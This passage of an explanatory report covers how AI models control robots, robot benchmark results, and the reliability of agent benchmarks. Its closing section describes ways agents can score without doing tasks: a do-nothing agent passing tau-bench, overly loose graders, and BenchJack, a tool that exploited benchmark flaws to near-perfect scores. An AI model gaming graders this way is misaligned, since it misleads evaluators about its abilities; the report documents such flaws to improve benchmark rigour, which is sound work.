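Newer agents save steps by sending several actions together. When Opus 4.8 was allowed to do this on OSWorld 2.0, its average number of steps fell from 191 to 103, and its strict score rose slightly, from 18.5% to 20.6%.

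Models have also become faster. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task and GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75. Both times are below the human median of about 96 minutes, but OpenAI used only the offline tasks, which may be shorter or longer on average than the full set. Astra also had a higher partial score, at 72.6% compared with 65.7% for Sol.

An agent that works unattended saves the user time even if it is no faster than a person. But after 40 minutes, the user may still have to find its mistakes. In the expense claim, that could mean checking every daily allowance against the policy and every attachment against the receipts, which is much of the work the user wanted to avoid.

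## How does an AI model control a robot?

A robot can't always undo its mistakes the way a desktop agent can correct a wrong allowance in an expense claim. If a robot tips over a cup, it can set the cup upright again, but the drink has already spilled.

Engineers connect AI models to robots in four main ways. The model can pick from a list of trained skills, write a program that runs the robot, use its training on robot data to produce movements directly, or act as a general-purpose agent that sends movement commands through tools. The designs differ in how much of the movement the model works out itself and whether it does so in advance or while the robot is working.

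### What the physical world adds

A robot arm typically has six or seven joints and can move between two places along many paths, some of which would hit the table. Many systems therefore let the model specify where the gripper should go, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles, a calculation called inverse kinematics.

The robot also needs new commands at a certain rate, measured in hertz (Hz), or commands per second. An arm bolted to a table can hold still while it waits for the next command, but a legged robot falls over. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimated that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands per second. The language models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

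Even a robot that can stand still while its model thinks may act too late. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a simulated kitchen in which time kept running while GPT-6 Astra was thinking. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but turned it off about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred.

Contact between a gripper and an object is hard to judge from pictures. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, had models lift bowls by pinching their thin walls. The gripper gave the same reading whether it had caught the wall or closed on nothing, so the only reliable check was to try lifting the bowl. In another task, a gripper squeezed the curved lid of a pen and launched it out of reach. The arms also sagged slightly, so a gripper didn't always end up where the model had sent it.

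Cameras often miss the part of the scene that the model needs to see. When Astra tried to put a flower in a vase with one arm, the camera on the robot's wrist couldn't see the mouth of the vase, and the flower fell beside it. On a robot with two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the opening, and then inserted the flower. Extra attempts also cause wear on the robot. Overheating in one robot's torso ended both of its attempts to collect flowers.

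### Choosing from a list of skills

In SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, a language model picks from a fixed list of skills that the robot has already learned, such as picking up a sponge. The model receives the user's request and the steps taken so far, and outputs the name of the next skill. It receives no images of the room, so by itself it might choose a skill that the robot can't carry out from where it is.

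SayCan therefore gives each skill a score:

score = usefulness × chance of success

Usefulness is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill as the next step. The chance of success comes from a separate model that has learned from the robot's experience and looks at the current camera image. Suppose a user asks for help with spilled coffee and the robot's gripper is empty. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

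| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the table | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| Open the fridge | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The language model alone would choose to wipe the table. SayCan picks up the sponge first, which makes wiping much more likely to succeed, and then scores the list again. The language model makes one decision per skill, while the skill sends commands to the motors much more often.

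SayCan can combine its skills in new ways, but it can't do a task that requires a skill it lacks. It also needs some way to notice failures. According to *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a successor called Inner Monologue feeds information about the environment back into the plan.

### Writing a program

*Code as Policies*, also from Google researchers, had the language model write a program instead of choosing a skill. The model gets the instruction and a set of functions for finding objects in camera images and moving the arm. To put a block 10 cm to the left of a bowl, it writes code that finds the bowl, subtracts 10 cm from its sideways coordinate and moves the block there. Nobody has to train a separate skill for placing objects to the left, but someone still has to supply the functions.

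*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) uses a coding agent to develop such programs on a real pair of robot arms. The agent, which runs Claude Opus 5.5, writes a program, tries it, examines the result and revises the code. If it can't work out a movement, it can ask a person to demonstrate by guiding the arms by hand while the system records video, the path of the arms and the joint positions at important moments. The agent can also build a simulation to answer a particular question, such as which of two paths avoids an obstacle. People may reset the scene up to ten times per task, not counting resets for demonstrations.

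The team then freezes the program and runs it without the agent. For the task of plugging in a charger, development took 2.6 hours and about 1.1 million tokens of output. Each run of the finished program took about 100 seconds and needed no calls to Claude. Across eight tasks, average run times ranged from 1 to 2.3 minutes, and 92% of runs succeeded.

A frozen program reads the cameras during every run, so unlike a recording of movements, it can adjust if the socket is a few centimeters to the left. But its rules don't change, so it may be unable to respond if something happens that the agent didn't plan for.

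The team also tried developing the charger program almost entirely in simulation and then moving it to the robot. The program failed every trial because it couldn't grasp the plug, probably because the simulated depth camera worked at close range, where the real one has blind spots. This failure shows why the agent needs to test its code on the real robot. The team made only one attempt with each development method, so smaller differences between methods could be luck.

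### Producing movements directly

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, usually along with the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements. It learns mainly from demonstrations, many of them recorded while people steer robots by remote control.

RT-2, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, writes its movements as action tokens, much as a language model writes words. It divides the range of each movement into 256 steps. If a gripper can move up to 5 cm in either direction, each step covers about 0.4 mm, and a move of 2 cm to the right becomes 179. The model writes one number for each direction, each rotation and the gripper, and software converts them back into a movement. Writing movements as tokens lets the robot use what the model learned from text and images on the web. But writing the numbers one after another is slow, and the largest version of RT-2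 produced only one to three commands per second.

Newer models get around this by producing an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, all at once. A chunk of 50 movements sent at 50 Hz lasts one second, which gives the model time to prepare the next one. Longer chunks make the motion smoother and require less computation, but the robot reacts later if an object slips.

π0, a 2024 model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, creates its chunks with flow matching, a method that gradually turns random numbers into movements. During training, the system mixes a demonstrated chunk *A* with random noise *N*:

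mixture = *t* × *A* + (1 − *t*) × *N*, where *t* is between 0 and 1

The model receives the mixture, the value of *t*, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict *A* − *N*, the change from the noise to the demonstration. To control the robot, it starts with pure noise and follows its predictions in small steps. Suppose the noise for one movement is −2 cm and the right movement is 4 cm. The predicted change is 6 cm, so ten steps of 0.6 cm reach 4 cm. The model does this for every movement in the chunk at once, without having to round them to one of 256 values.

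The random start is useful because a task often has several good solutions. If half the demonstrations go around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that learned the average would hit the cup. With flow matching, some starting points produce a path to the left and others a path to the right.

Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.5, adds training data from a wider range of sources, including some that don't involve robots, to help it work in unfamiliar places. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, from 2025, splits the work between a large model in a data center, which interprets the images and the instruction, and a small one on the robot, which produces the movements at about 50 Hz. Helix, a model for humanoid robots, has a similar division. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Helix's fast part runs at 200 Hz.

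### Steering with tool calls

A general model can also control a robot with the same loop it uses on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra two tools, one for moving the arms and one for giving up. At each turn, Astra received three camera images, the positions of both grippers and the joint angles. It then chose a new target for one or both arms. Ordinary software rejected impossible targets, planned a path to the others and sent movement commands 25 times a second. Astra then received new images and a note of how far the gripper was from its target, for example 20 mm.

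Astra didn't get depth measurements, so it had to judge distances from the images. Zhou and colleagues found that its depth estimates were off by about 2 to 4 cm on average in three example tasks. That error may not matter when reaching for a large box, but it is far too big for inserting a plug.

The loop gives Astra a chance to correct such errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this by secretly shifting every movement by an average of 10 cm in a random direction. In one attempt, an early movement landed far to the right of the object, but Astra kept adjusting until it had a grip. In another test, they reversed the directions of the coordinates, and Astra noted that it had confused forward and back. Astra had succeeded in all eight attempts without interference, but it failed at least half of the eight in each test.

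Performance also depends on the form of the commands. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra did worse when it had to set joint angles instead of gripper positions. It did better and used fewer than half as many tokens when it could choose how many movements to send at a time, from one to four. In *VICTR* (2026), Astra wrote its own software for streaming commands to the robot at 30 Hz and then planned one to three seconds of movement at a time.

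Models still spend most of the time thinking. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, the standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, but Astra needed 55 minutes of computation on average. The delay can cause failures on real robots. Leet and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon sometimes left an arm raised for so long while thinking that the arm overheated.

### How the designs compare

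| | List of skills | Program | VLA | General model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot training data** | Practice at every skill | None, but demonstrations help | Large collections of demonstrations | None |
| **Speed** | Pauses between skills | 1 to 2.3 minutes per task in ACE-CaP-0 | Often 50 commands per second | Often many minutes per task |
| **Precision** | Depends on the skill | Can be high if the sensors are reliable | Best on tasks similar to its training | Errors of centimeters before correction |
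| **Model costs** | Training, then short calls to a language model | Hours of development, then almost nothing | Expensive training, then cheap runs | About $0.40 to $4.50 per stage of a task |
| **New task** | Only new combinations of old skills | A new program | Usually new demonstrations | Can try immediately |

The costs for general models come from Leet and colleagues, who tested nine models on real robot arms. The fastest setup, a high-speed version of Astra, took 1.1 minutes and cost $4.51 per stage, which is a step such as putting one object in a safe. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 4.2 minutes per stage but cost $0.38. These costs include failed attempts.

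General models may not need robot training data, but they often need people to do some preparation first. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra failed in all three attempts to grasp something with a robot's five-fingered hands. After a person wrote out how the hands should close, it succeeded in all three attempts.

Writing a program in advance can also make a general model more precise. ACE-CaP-0's program plugged in the charger in all 30 trials, while Astra, controlling several robots directly, failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. The comparison is uneven because ACE-CaP-0's agent had demonstrations and could practice beforehand, and Astra had neither advantage. But the program design is what makes practice possible, and the results can be reused afterward with almost no extra work.

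### Specialized or general models?

The best argument for specialized models is that a robot has to carry out the right action as well as choose it. One RoboDojo task requires the robot to play a game tile that matches its opponent's. Zhang and colleagues saw Astra choose the right tile, but it never completed the task in 50 attempts, while the best VLA succeeded 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that trained models also did much better than Astra on a humanoid with jointed fingers. They suspect that demonstrations teach these models how to coordinate the fingers, which Astra has to work out by reasoning. *VICTR* likewise concludes that Astra plans well but that robot-specific models are still better at carrying out the movements.

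Supporters of general models can point to RoboDojo, where Astra's overall score was slightly higher than those of all 40 specialized models on the public leaderboard. Astra did especially well on tasks that require some thought, such as completing an equation. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports a larger lead on tasks that depend on remembering earlier events, 31 points over the best entry on the leaderboard of the benchmark it used.

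The RoboDojo simulator pauses while the model thinks, which gives Astra an important advantage in these comparisons. Astra also received written task descriptions, which the specialized models didn't have. Two other general models at the time, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, completed fewer than 2% of the tasks with the same tools.

But general models are improving quickly. Leet and colleagues connect this to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods backed by more computing power eventually beat methods built on specialist knowledge. On their real-world tasks, the best average score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. In less than two months, the highest speed rose by a factor of 4.4 and the lowest cost per stage fell by a factor of 6.2. Four months is a short period for a trend, and the best score is already 48%, so it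 can double only once more. The gains in speed may matter more, because general models are still too slow for most real work.

*How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, points out that robotics labs mostly try to scale up their own models with their own data, so a new general model doesn't usually lead directly to better robot models. It argues that a capable enough general model could bypass that process, either by controlling robots itself or by greatly improving how robot models are trained.

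The two kinds of model can also work together. In July, Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a VLA called MolmoAct. The language models could accept, change or replace each movement it proposed. On familiar tasks, every pairing did worse than MolmoAct alone. The language models, including the strongest, Claude Mythos Preview, too often overruled good suggestions. On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, some of the supervisors helped.

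Later tests with Astra and π0.5 on RoboDojo were more encouraging. When Astra reviewed π0.5's proposed movements four at a time, the pair did much better than either model alone and used only about 9% more tokens than Astra alone. When Astra only set goals and left the movements to π0.5, the pair did no better than π0.5 alone. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) also found that Astra could usefully correct the target and get the gripper into position before π0.5 took over.

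Other systems let a general model prepare in advance. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practices a task five times with a simulated humanoid and keeps only the notes and code it wrote, which it then uses in rooms it hasn't seen before. ACE-CaP-0 removes the model once the code is ready. A model's slowness matters much less when it has hours to write and test a program and doesn't have to react in a fraction of a second.

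## How well do AI-controlled robots perform outside a demonstration?

A video of a robot folding a shirt shows that it can do the task, but not how often it fails or how long it takes. Repeated trials give a better idea of both, though their results depend heavily on where they take place. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gave a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and 12% on real household tasks.

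Robots have improved a lot since then. GPT-6 Astra has nearly perfect scores on several simulated benchmarks, and in a laboratory it moved solid objects successfully in 17 of 18 trials. But general models are still slow, and they often fail when a task involves an exact fit, soft materials or a long series of steps. On a Mercedes-Benz production line, a humanoid robot sorted parts with a 96% success rate. If that rate is per part, someone would have to deal with about 40 failures for every 1,000 parts.

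### A perfect score, with help

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a study led by the Chinese company SenseTime, tested Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks in October 2026. For most of them, Astra first studied recordings from the benchmark's training data and saved its own notes, reference movements and code. It then attempted the tasks under the standard limit on robot steps and under a limit ten times as high. These are some of the success rates:

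| Benchmark | What the robot does | Best earlier result | Astra, standard limit | Astra, ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ | Short series of tabletop tasks among clutter | 82.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Familiar tasks with altered scenes or instructions | 92.6% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Chains of 9 to 16 skills | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| RoboDojo | 42 tasks, some of them very precise | 31.4% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
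| Bench2Dex | Work with two jointed hands | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| BEHAVIOR | Whole household chores | 14.8% | 37.0% | Not tested |
| LHPR-VLN | Finding several places in order | 5.3% | 21.1% | 28.9% |

On LIBERO-Long++, Astra succeeded in 117 of 120 attempts within the standard step limit and needed extra steps for the other three. On RoboDojo, extra steps tripled its success rate, because it often noticed a mistake but needed more time to correct it. Extra steps helped much less on tasks that required finding several places in order, where Astra tended to lose track of its route and wander.

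The recordings helped too. On four humanoid tasks from another benchmark, SIMPLE, they raised successes from 85 to 109 out of 120. The benefit shrank when the test tasks differed from the recorded ones. Families usually won't have recordings of a robot doing a new chore, so the scores without recordings may better indicate how well robots would perform at home.

Even tasks that Astra had nearly mastered took a long time. An average attempt on LIBERO-Long++ lasted 53 minutes and used about a million tokens, which the team estimates cost roughly a dollar. Under the higher limit, an attempt on RoboDojo took more than three hours on average.

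Extra time also let Astra undo its own work. In one RoboDojo task, it had put away a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on their stand. It then went back to adjust an earcup, pulled the headphones off the stand and ran out of steps before it could hang them up again. In another task, it concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table.

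### From single movements to whole jobs

In November 2026, a month after its first tests with physical robot arms, Artificial Analysis published results for AI models controlling a simulated humanoid robot. Each model attempted ten tasks, with ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

How hard a task is for people was a poor guide to how well the models did. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed to play a melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus or fit a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt at the laundry ended with any item in the washing machine. Adding on an abacus takes some thought but only small, predictable movements, while a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

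Tests in October on RoboColiseum, a platform with 78 simulated tasks, showed a similar weakness. Two specialized robot policies led overall with 77.5 and 76.9 points, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 76.3 and GPT-6 Astra with 76.0, according to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. On general manipulation, however, the four general models scored between 39 and 47, while the specialized policies in the comparison scored between 63 and 66. Opus, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol made up the difference by following instructions and judging space better.

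Poor images lowered the scores of all four general models. RoboColiseum blocked part of the lens, dropped frames at random and added visual noise. GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following instructions fell from 95.5 to about 18, while Opus's fell by about 20 points to about 76. A camera in a dusty workshop could easily have similar problems, so two models that score equally with clear images may not be equally useful there.

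Robots' Last Exam tests AI models on whole jobs instead of single tasks. Its team rebuilt real workplaces in simulation and asked models to make milk tea, prepare coffee or scan a customer's shopping, without step-by-step instructions. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports the first results, from November. Using a simulated two-armed robot on wheels, none of the nine models completed any of the 16 jobs, with one attempt at each.

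In a separate test, the models controlled two free-floating grippers with no arms or base. Fable 5.2 completed 5 of the 16 jobs, Opus 5.5 completed 2 and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 1. These results suggest that much of the difficulty comes from moving a body through a cramped workplace, though the models still failed most jobs without a body. Fable 5.2 used 38% of its tool calls to write code and handle files, for example to process camera images so that it could see more clearly, while GPT-6.2 Astra used none for this. Fable's approach was slow, taking about five hours per job.

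Models did much better when they could start partway through a job. Opus 5.5 completed 39 of 80 stages (49%) when the simulator set up each one correctly in advance, but only 2 of 16 whole jobs (12.5%). If a job had five stages and the model had a 49% chance at each, it would finish the whole job about 3% of the time (0.49⁵). Opus may have done better than that because some jobs consist mostly of easy stages. In a real job, the model also has to continue from the results of its own earlier stages. If it doesn't press the coffee grounds firmly enough, it has to start the next stage with loose grounds, while the separate test would have started that stage with the grounds pressed correctly.

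Checking only the final result of a simulated task can also hide mistakes. In the SenseTime team's simulated home, where Astra had charred an egg, it also left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. It closed the door before the end, so a check of the final state would have missed this. Astra also kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, and the sink overflowed.

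### What happens on real robots

For its laboratory trials, the SenseTime team put Astra in control of eight real robots, including single arms, a wheeled robot and a humanoid. Astra had no recordings to study, though people supplied some written guidance. A trial normally had an hour instead of a fixed number of steps, and a person judged the result. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* lists times for many of the trials:

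| Task | Robot | Successes | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks in a box | Single arm | 6 of 6 | 7–11 minutes |
| Fold a garment | Single arm | 2 of 4 | 10–15 minutes |
| Fold a dark-blue cloth | Single arm | 1 of 2 | 9 and 196 minutes |
| Insert a plug | Two different single arms | 0 of 8 | 7–37 minutes |
| Pick up a toy and drop it | Humanoid | 2 of 3 | Over an hour |

The successful attempt at the dark-blue cloth took 196 minutes. A third arm failed to insert the plug in three more trials, bringing the total to 0 successes in 11 trials. On one of the arms, Astra gripped the plug without checking whether it could insert it from that position. In one attempt, it made 117 tool calls and used 10.6 million tokens, which the team estimated cost about $11, before it backed away and reported that it couldn't confirm the insertion.

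Astra did better on some other robots. A two-armed robot succeeded in all 14 trials that the team chose to report. These trials covered 12 tasks, including folding a T-shirt and putting pens in a holder, and the robot attempted most of the tasks only once. A wheeled robot that had to search for things succeeded in 9 of 23 trials.

Real robots can't keep retrying indefinitely after mistakes. When a gripper pressed against the table or a plug hit its socket too hard, the robot often shut down to protect itself, and Astra couldn't restart it. One robot hand reached 62°C after repeatedly straining at an object. People also had to be present throughout. An operator kept a hand on an emergency stop, and for one robot arm, someone approved every movement in advance.

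The best laboratory results come from programs that an agent wrote and tested beforehand. *ACE-CaP-0* reports 221 successes in 240 trials on a pair of real arms:

| Task | Successes in 30 trials | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a charger | 30 | 1.7 minutes |
| Put scattered chicken pieces on a plate | 29 | 1.1 minutes |
| Turn a parcel to face the right way | 28 | 1.0 minutes |
| Put cups inside one another | 28 | 1.6 minutes |
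| Put flowers in a vase | 27 | 1.4 minutes |
| Uncap a bottle | 27 | 2.2 minutes |
| Pack a pair of shoes | 27 | 2.3 minutes |
| Pack bags of bread | 25 | 1.9 minutes |

Thirty trials are a lot for robotics, but too few to establish very high reliability. A program that fails one time in ten would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of succeeding in all 30. So even the perfect result with the charger shows only that the program probably works at least 90% of the time in similar conditions. The team hasn't yet tested the programs in other conditions.

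How well the programs worked also depended on the help the agent received. Its charger program succeeded in 60% of trials when the agent could ask only for written advice, and in 87% when it could also ask for demonstrations. When the agent received all the advice and demonstrations at the start, its program succeeded in only 53% of trials, perhaps because the help didn't address problems that came up later. Each rate comes from a single program, so some of the difference could be luck.

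Results for robot programs also vary widely between models. On *CodeActionBench* (2026), which has 25 tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73.3% of attempts and Claude Opus 5 in up to 49.3%. Across all nine combinations of model and harness, 27.3% of attempts succeeded.

Developing a program in simulation first can work, even though it failed for ACE-CaP-0's charger. In Robots' Last Exam, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a garbage bag. After being debugged in simulation, the programs succeeded in 85.6% of trials on real arms, and the success rate for each task was 8 to 13 points lower than in simulation. However, the simulated cameras, grippers and scene were carefully matched to the real ones. The tasks were also much shorter than making a latte, so the result doesn't show that a model's simulation score on a whole job would carry over to real robots.

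### A sharp rise since September

Robot scores have risen especially fast in the past few months. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one rating for each policy. Playground sells evaluations to robot developers, so it benefits from interest in its rankings, but its article includes plenty of evidence that robots aren't ready for most work.

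The rating works much like a chess rating. The difference between two policies' ratings gives the odds that one will outscore the other on the same benchmark:

odds = 10^(difference in ratings / 400)

A 400-point lead in rating means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated policy, and a 120-point lead means odds of about 2 to 1. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 2,051 and π0, the best policy in October 2024, is rated about 1,250, so the odds are about 100 to 1 in GPT-6.2 Astra's favor.

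For two years, the leading policy's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months. Playground calculates that they have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026, but nearly all of that rise happened in eight days. They stayed near 20 to 1 until early November, then rose to about 50 to 1 with Fable 5.2 and 104 to 1 with GPT-6.2 Astra. These two releases could be the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

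High odds don't mean that a robot is 100 times as useful, either. A policy that completed 52% of the tasks on every benchmark would always outscore one that completed 50%, so the odds in its favor would be enormous. A more practical measure is the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. Recent progress by this measure has been very fast. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months.

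Other results also show a steep rise, at least in simulation. Earlier in 2026, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a specialized robot policy, raised the best average score on RoboDojo from 13.07 to 20.07. By October, the SenseTime team had scored 57.10 by combining GPT-6 Astra with the specialized model π0.5.

The cause of the latest jump is less clear. Models that are good at coding are usually good at controlling robots, but GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than expected from its coding scores, and Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Playground believes that developers have begun to train their general models specifically for robots, though it concedes that public results can't confirm this. If Playground is right, the first round of such training may have brought easy gains that later rounds won't repeat. Specialized robot models have stayed on the slower two-year trend.

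In RoboDojo-RC, a version of RoboDojo with physical robots, the best general model completes only about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in tokens. This covers about ten attempts, at roughly 3 minutes and $12 each.

Playground calculates that if the pace since September continued for a year, the best model would complete nine in ten of these tasks. The time and cost per completed task would fall to about 3 minutes and $12. At the slower two-year pace, the model would complete about a quarter of the tasks. The gap between the forecasts reflects how little anyone can predict from less than three months of data.

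### Robots on a production line

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, in November 2026. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that it succeeded more often than the previous model at picking up pastries with tongs (100%, up from 5%), closing a toolbox (93%, up from 0%) and folding trousers (40%, up from 0%). The robot was also 20% to 30% faster.

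The model also controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, on a Mercedes-Benz production line. The robot took car parts out of full bins and placed them in trays to match the vehicles coming down the line. A second Google model kept track of the order of work. Apptronik's chief executive said the model needed only a few weeks of extra training, and that its performance dropped very little when the robot moved to the real line.

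The robot's success rate was 96%. This is better evidence of practical use than a laboratory score, because the robot did a useful job in a place that wasn't built for testing it. But it was a proof of concept, and the article doesn't report how many parts the robot handled, how many hours it ran or how often a person stepped in. If it handled only a few parts, the 96% figure is imprecise. With 48 successes in 50 attempts, for example, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%.

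It is also unclear whether the 96% refers to single parts or whole trays. If it refers to parts, the robot will fail with about 40 in every 1,000. If a tray holds ten parts and the failures are independent, about two-thirds of the trays will be completely right (0.96¹⁰). The consequences depend on the kind of failure. A worker can quickly add a part the robot left in the bin, but a wrong part in a tray might go unnoticed until someone tries to fit it to a car.

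Factory managers need to know how fast a robot works and how long it can run without help. PhAIL, a leaderboard for robot models on real hardware, measures these as units per hour and the average time between failures or human assists, according to *PhAIL ranks top robotics foundation models on real hardware* (Hernández Dalas, 2026). Its first test had four vision-language-action models move items from one bin to another, a job that some warehouses repeat thousands of times a day. *Introducing PhAIL* argues that other benchmarks don't measure speed and reliability over hundreds of runs, and public figures from working sites are hard to find.

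A hypothetical robot shows why the second measure matters so much. If it handles 120 parts an hour with a success rate of 96%, it will fail about once every 12 or 13 minutes, so a worker has to stay close by. With a success rate of 99.9% at the same speed, it will fail about once every eight hours, and one worker could look after a row of robots.

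## Can the benchmark scores be trusted?

Benchmark scores depend on graders, which can reject good work or give an agent credit for work it never did. Audits have found scores that were off by more than 10 points in either direction.

A score depends partly on the harness, the time limit, the state of the test computer and luck. Most benchmarks can still separate strong agents from weak ones, but they are much less reliable for ranking agents a few points apart or estimating what share of real tasks an agent could do.

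### Good work marked as failure

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited 150 attempts that graders had marked as failures on five benchmarks of web, office and desktop tasks. Two AI models judged every attempt from its full record, including screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 attempts, including all the ones the models disagreed on.

They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it, and in 7 the task was impossible or the test environment was broken. Another 5 were unclear.

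| Benchmark | Setting | Failures checked | Good work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Copies of websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Websites, with tasks that depend on images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | ServiceNow business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Questions about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

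On WebArena, an agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts about books, but the grader rejected the answer. One OSWorld task was to give the battery percentage of a virtual computer that had no battery.

The samples are too small to rank the five benchmarks, and even the overall error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%. The rate also depends on who is judging. Two models and two groups of people judged the same 104 attempts, and the share of verdicts they found to be wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

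If 10.7% of the attempts marked as failures were actually correct, as in this sample, an agent with a score of 60% really completed about 64% of the tasks. But the audit can't show whether scores are too low overall, because it didn't examine any attempts marked as successes, some of which may have been wrong.

For the 122 genuine failures, Dong and colleagues also looked for the earliest decisive mistake. In 39.3% of cases, the agent didn't check its work or react to what the screen showed. In one WorkArena attempt, for example, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Another 35.2% of failures came from a bad plan or a misread task, and only 13.9% from problems carrying out a sensible plan, such as clicking the wrong control. These categories are less certain than the verdicts because the two AI judges often disagreed about the cause. Most of the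 web attempts come from a collection published in 2025, so current agents may fail differently.

### What changed when researchers repaired a benchmark

The repair of 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows how much faulty tasks can affect a score. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults into three kinds, and some tasks had more than one. In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests didn't match. For example, the tests for one database task rejected any solution that changed even one byte of the database file, but the instructions didn't mention this rule. Twelve tasks depended on outside software or websites that had changed since the release, and eight had problems with computing resources or the test environment.

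Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions of the benchmark. Scores rose by as much as 12 points after the repairs, although the two weakest agents did slightly worse. Five tasks accounted for 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Before the repairs, at most 15% of attempts at each of these five tasks passed, even though agents had often solved them. More than half passed afterward.

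The ranking changed much less than the scores. The agents' scores on the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places. Correcting the BIRD database questions, where errors were more common, reordered the agents far more.

Careful checking before release doesn't prevent every problem. The OSWorld team spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks, according to XLANG Lab, and still had to deal with about 300 reported problems later.

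### Passing without doing the work

A grader can also be too generous. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a trustworthy score:

- Task validity: an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
- Outcome validity: the grader accepts an attempt if, and only if, the agent completed the task.

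τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, broke the first condition. Some of its airline customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse. An agent that did nothing at all therefore passed these tasks. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent running GPT-4o, without reading a single rule.

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten left out information that readers need. On KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics chips, the tests tried too few kinds of input and overstated the rate of correct code by 31 points. Loose text matching inflated WebArena scores by 5.2%. The matching was also too strict in other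 cases, where Dong and colleagues found correct answers marked wrong.

An agent that deliberately exploits such weaknesses can score much higher than one that benefits from them by accident. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a tool called BenchJack that searches a benchmark for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. It can use only the information and actions an agent would have during a normal test. It found 219 flaws in all and reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena, without solving a single task.

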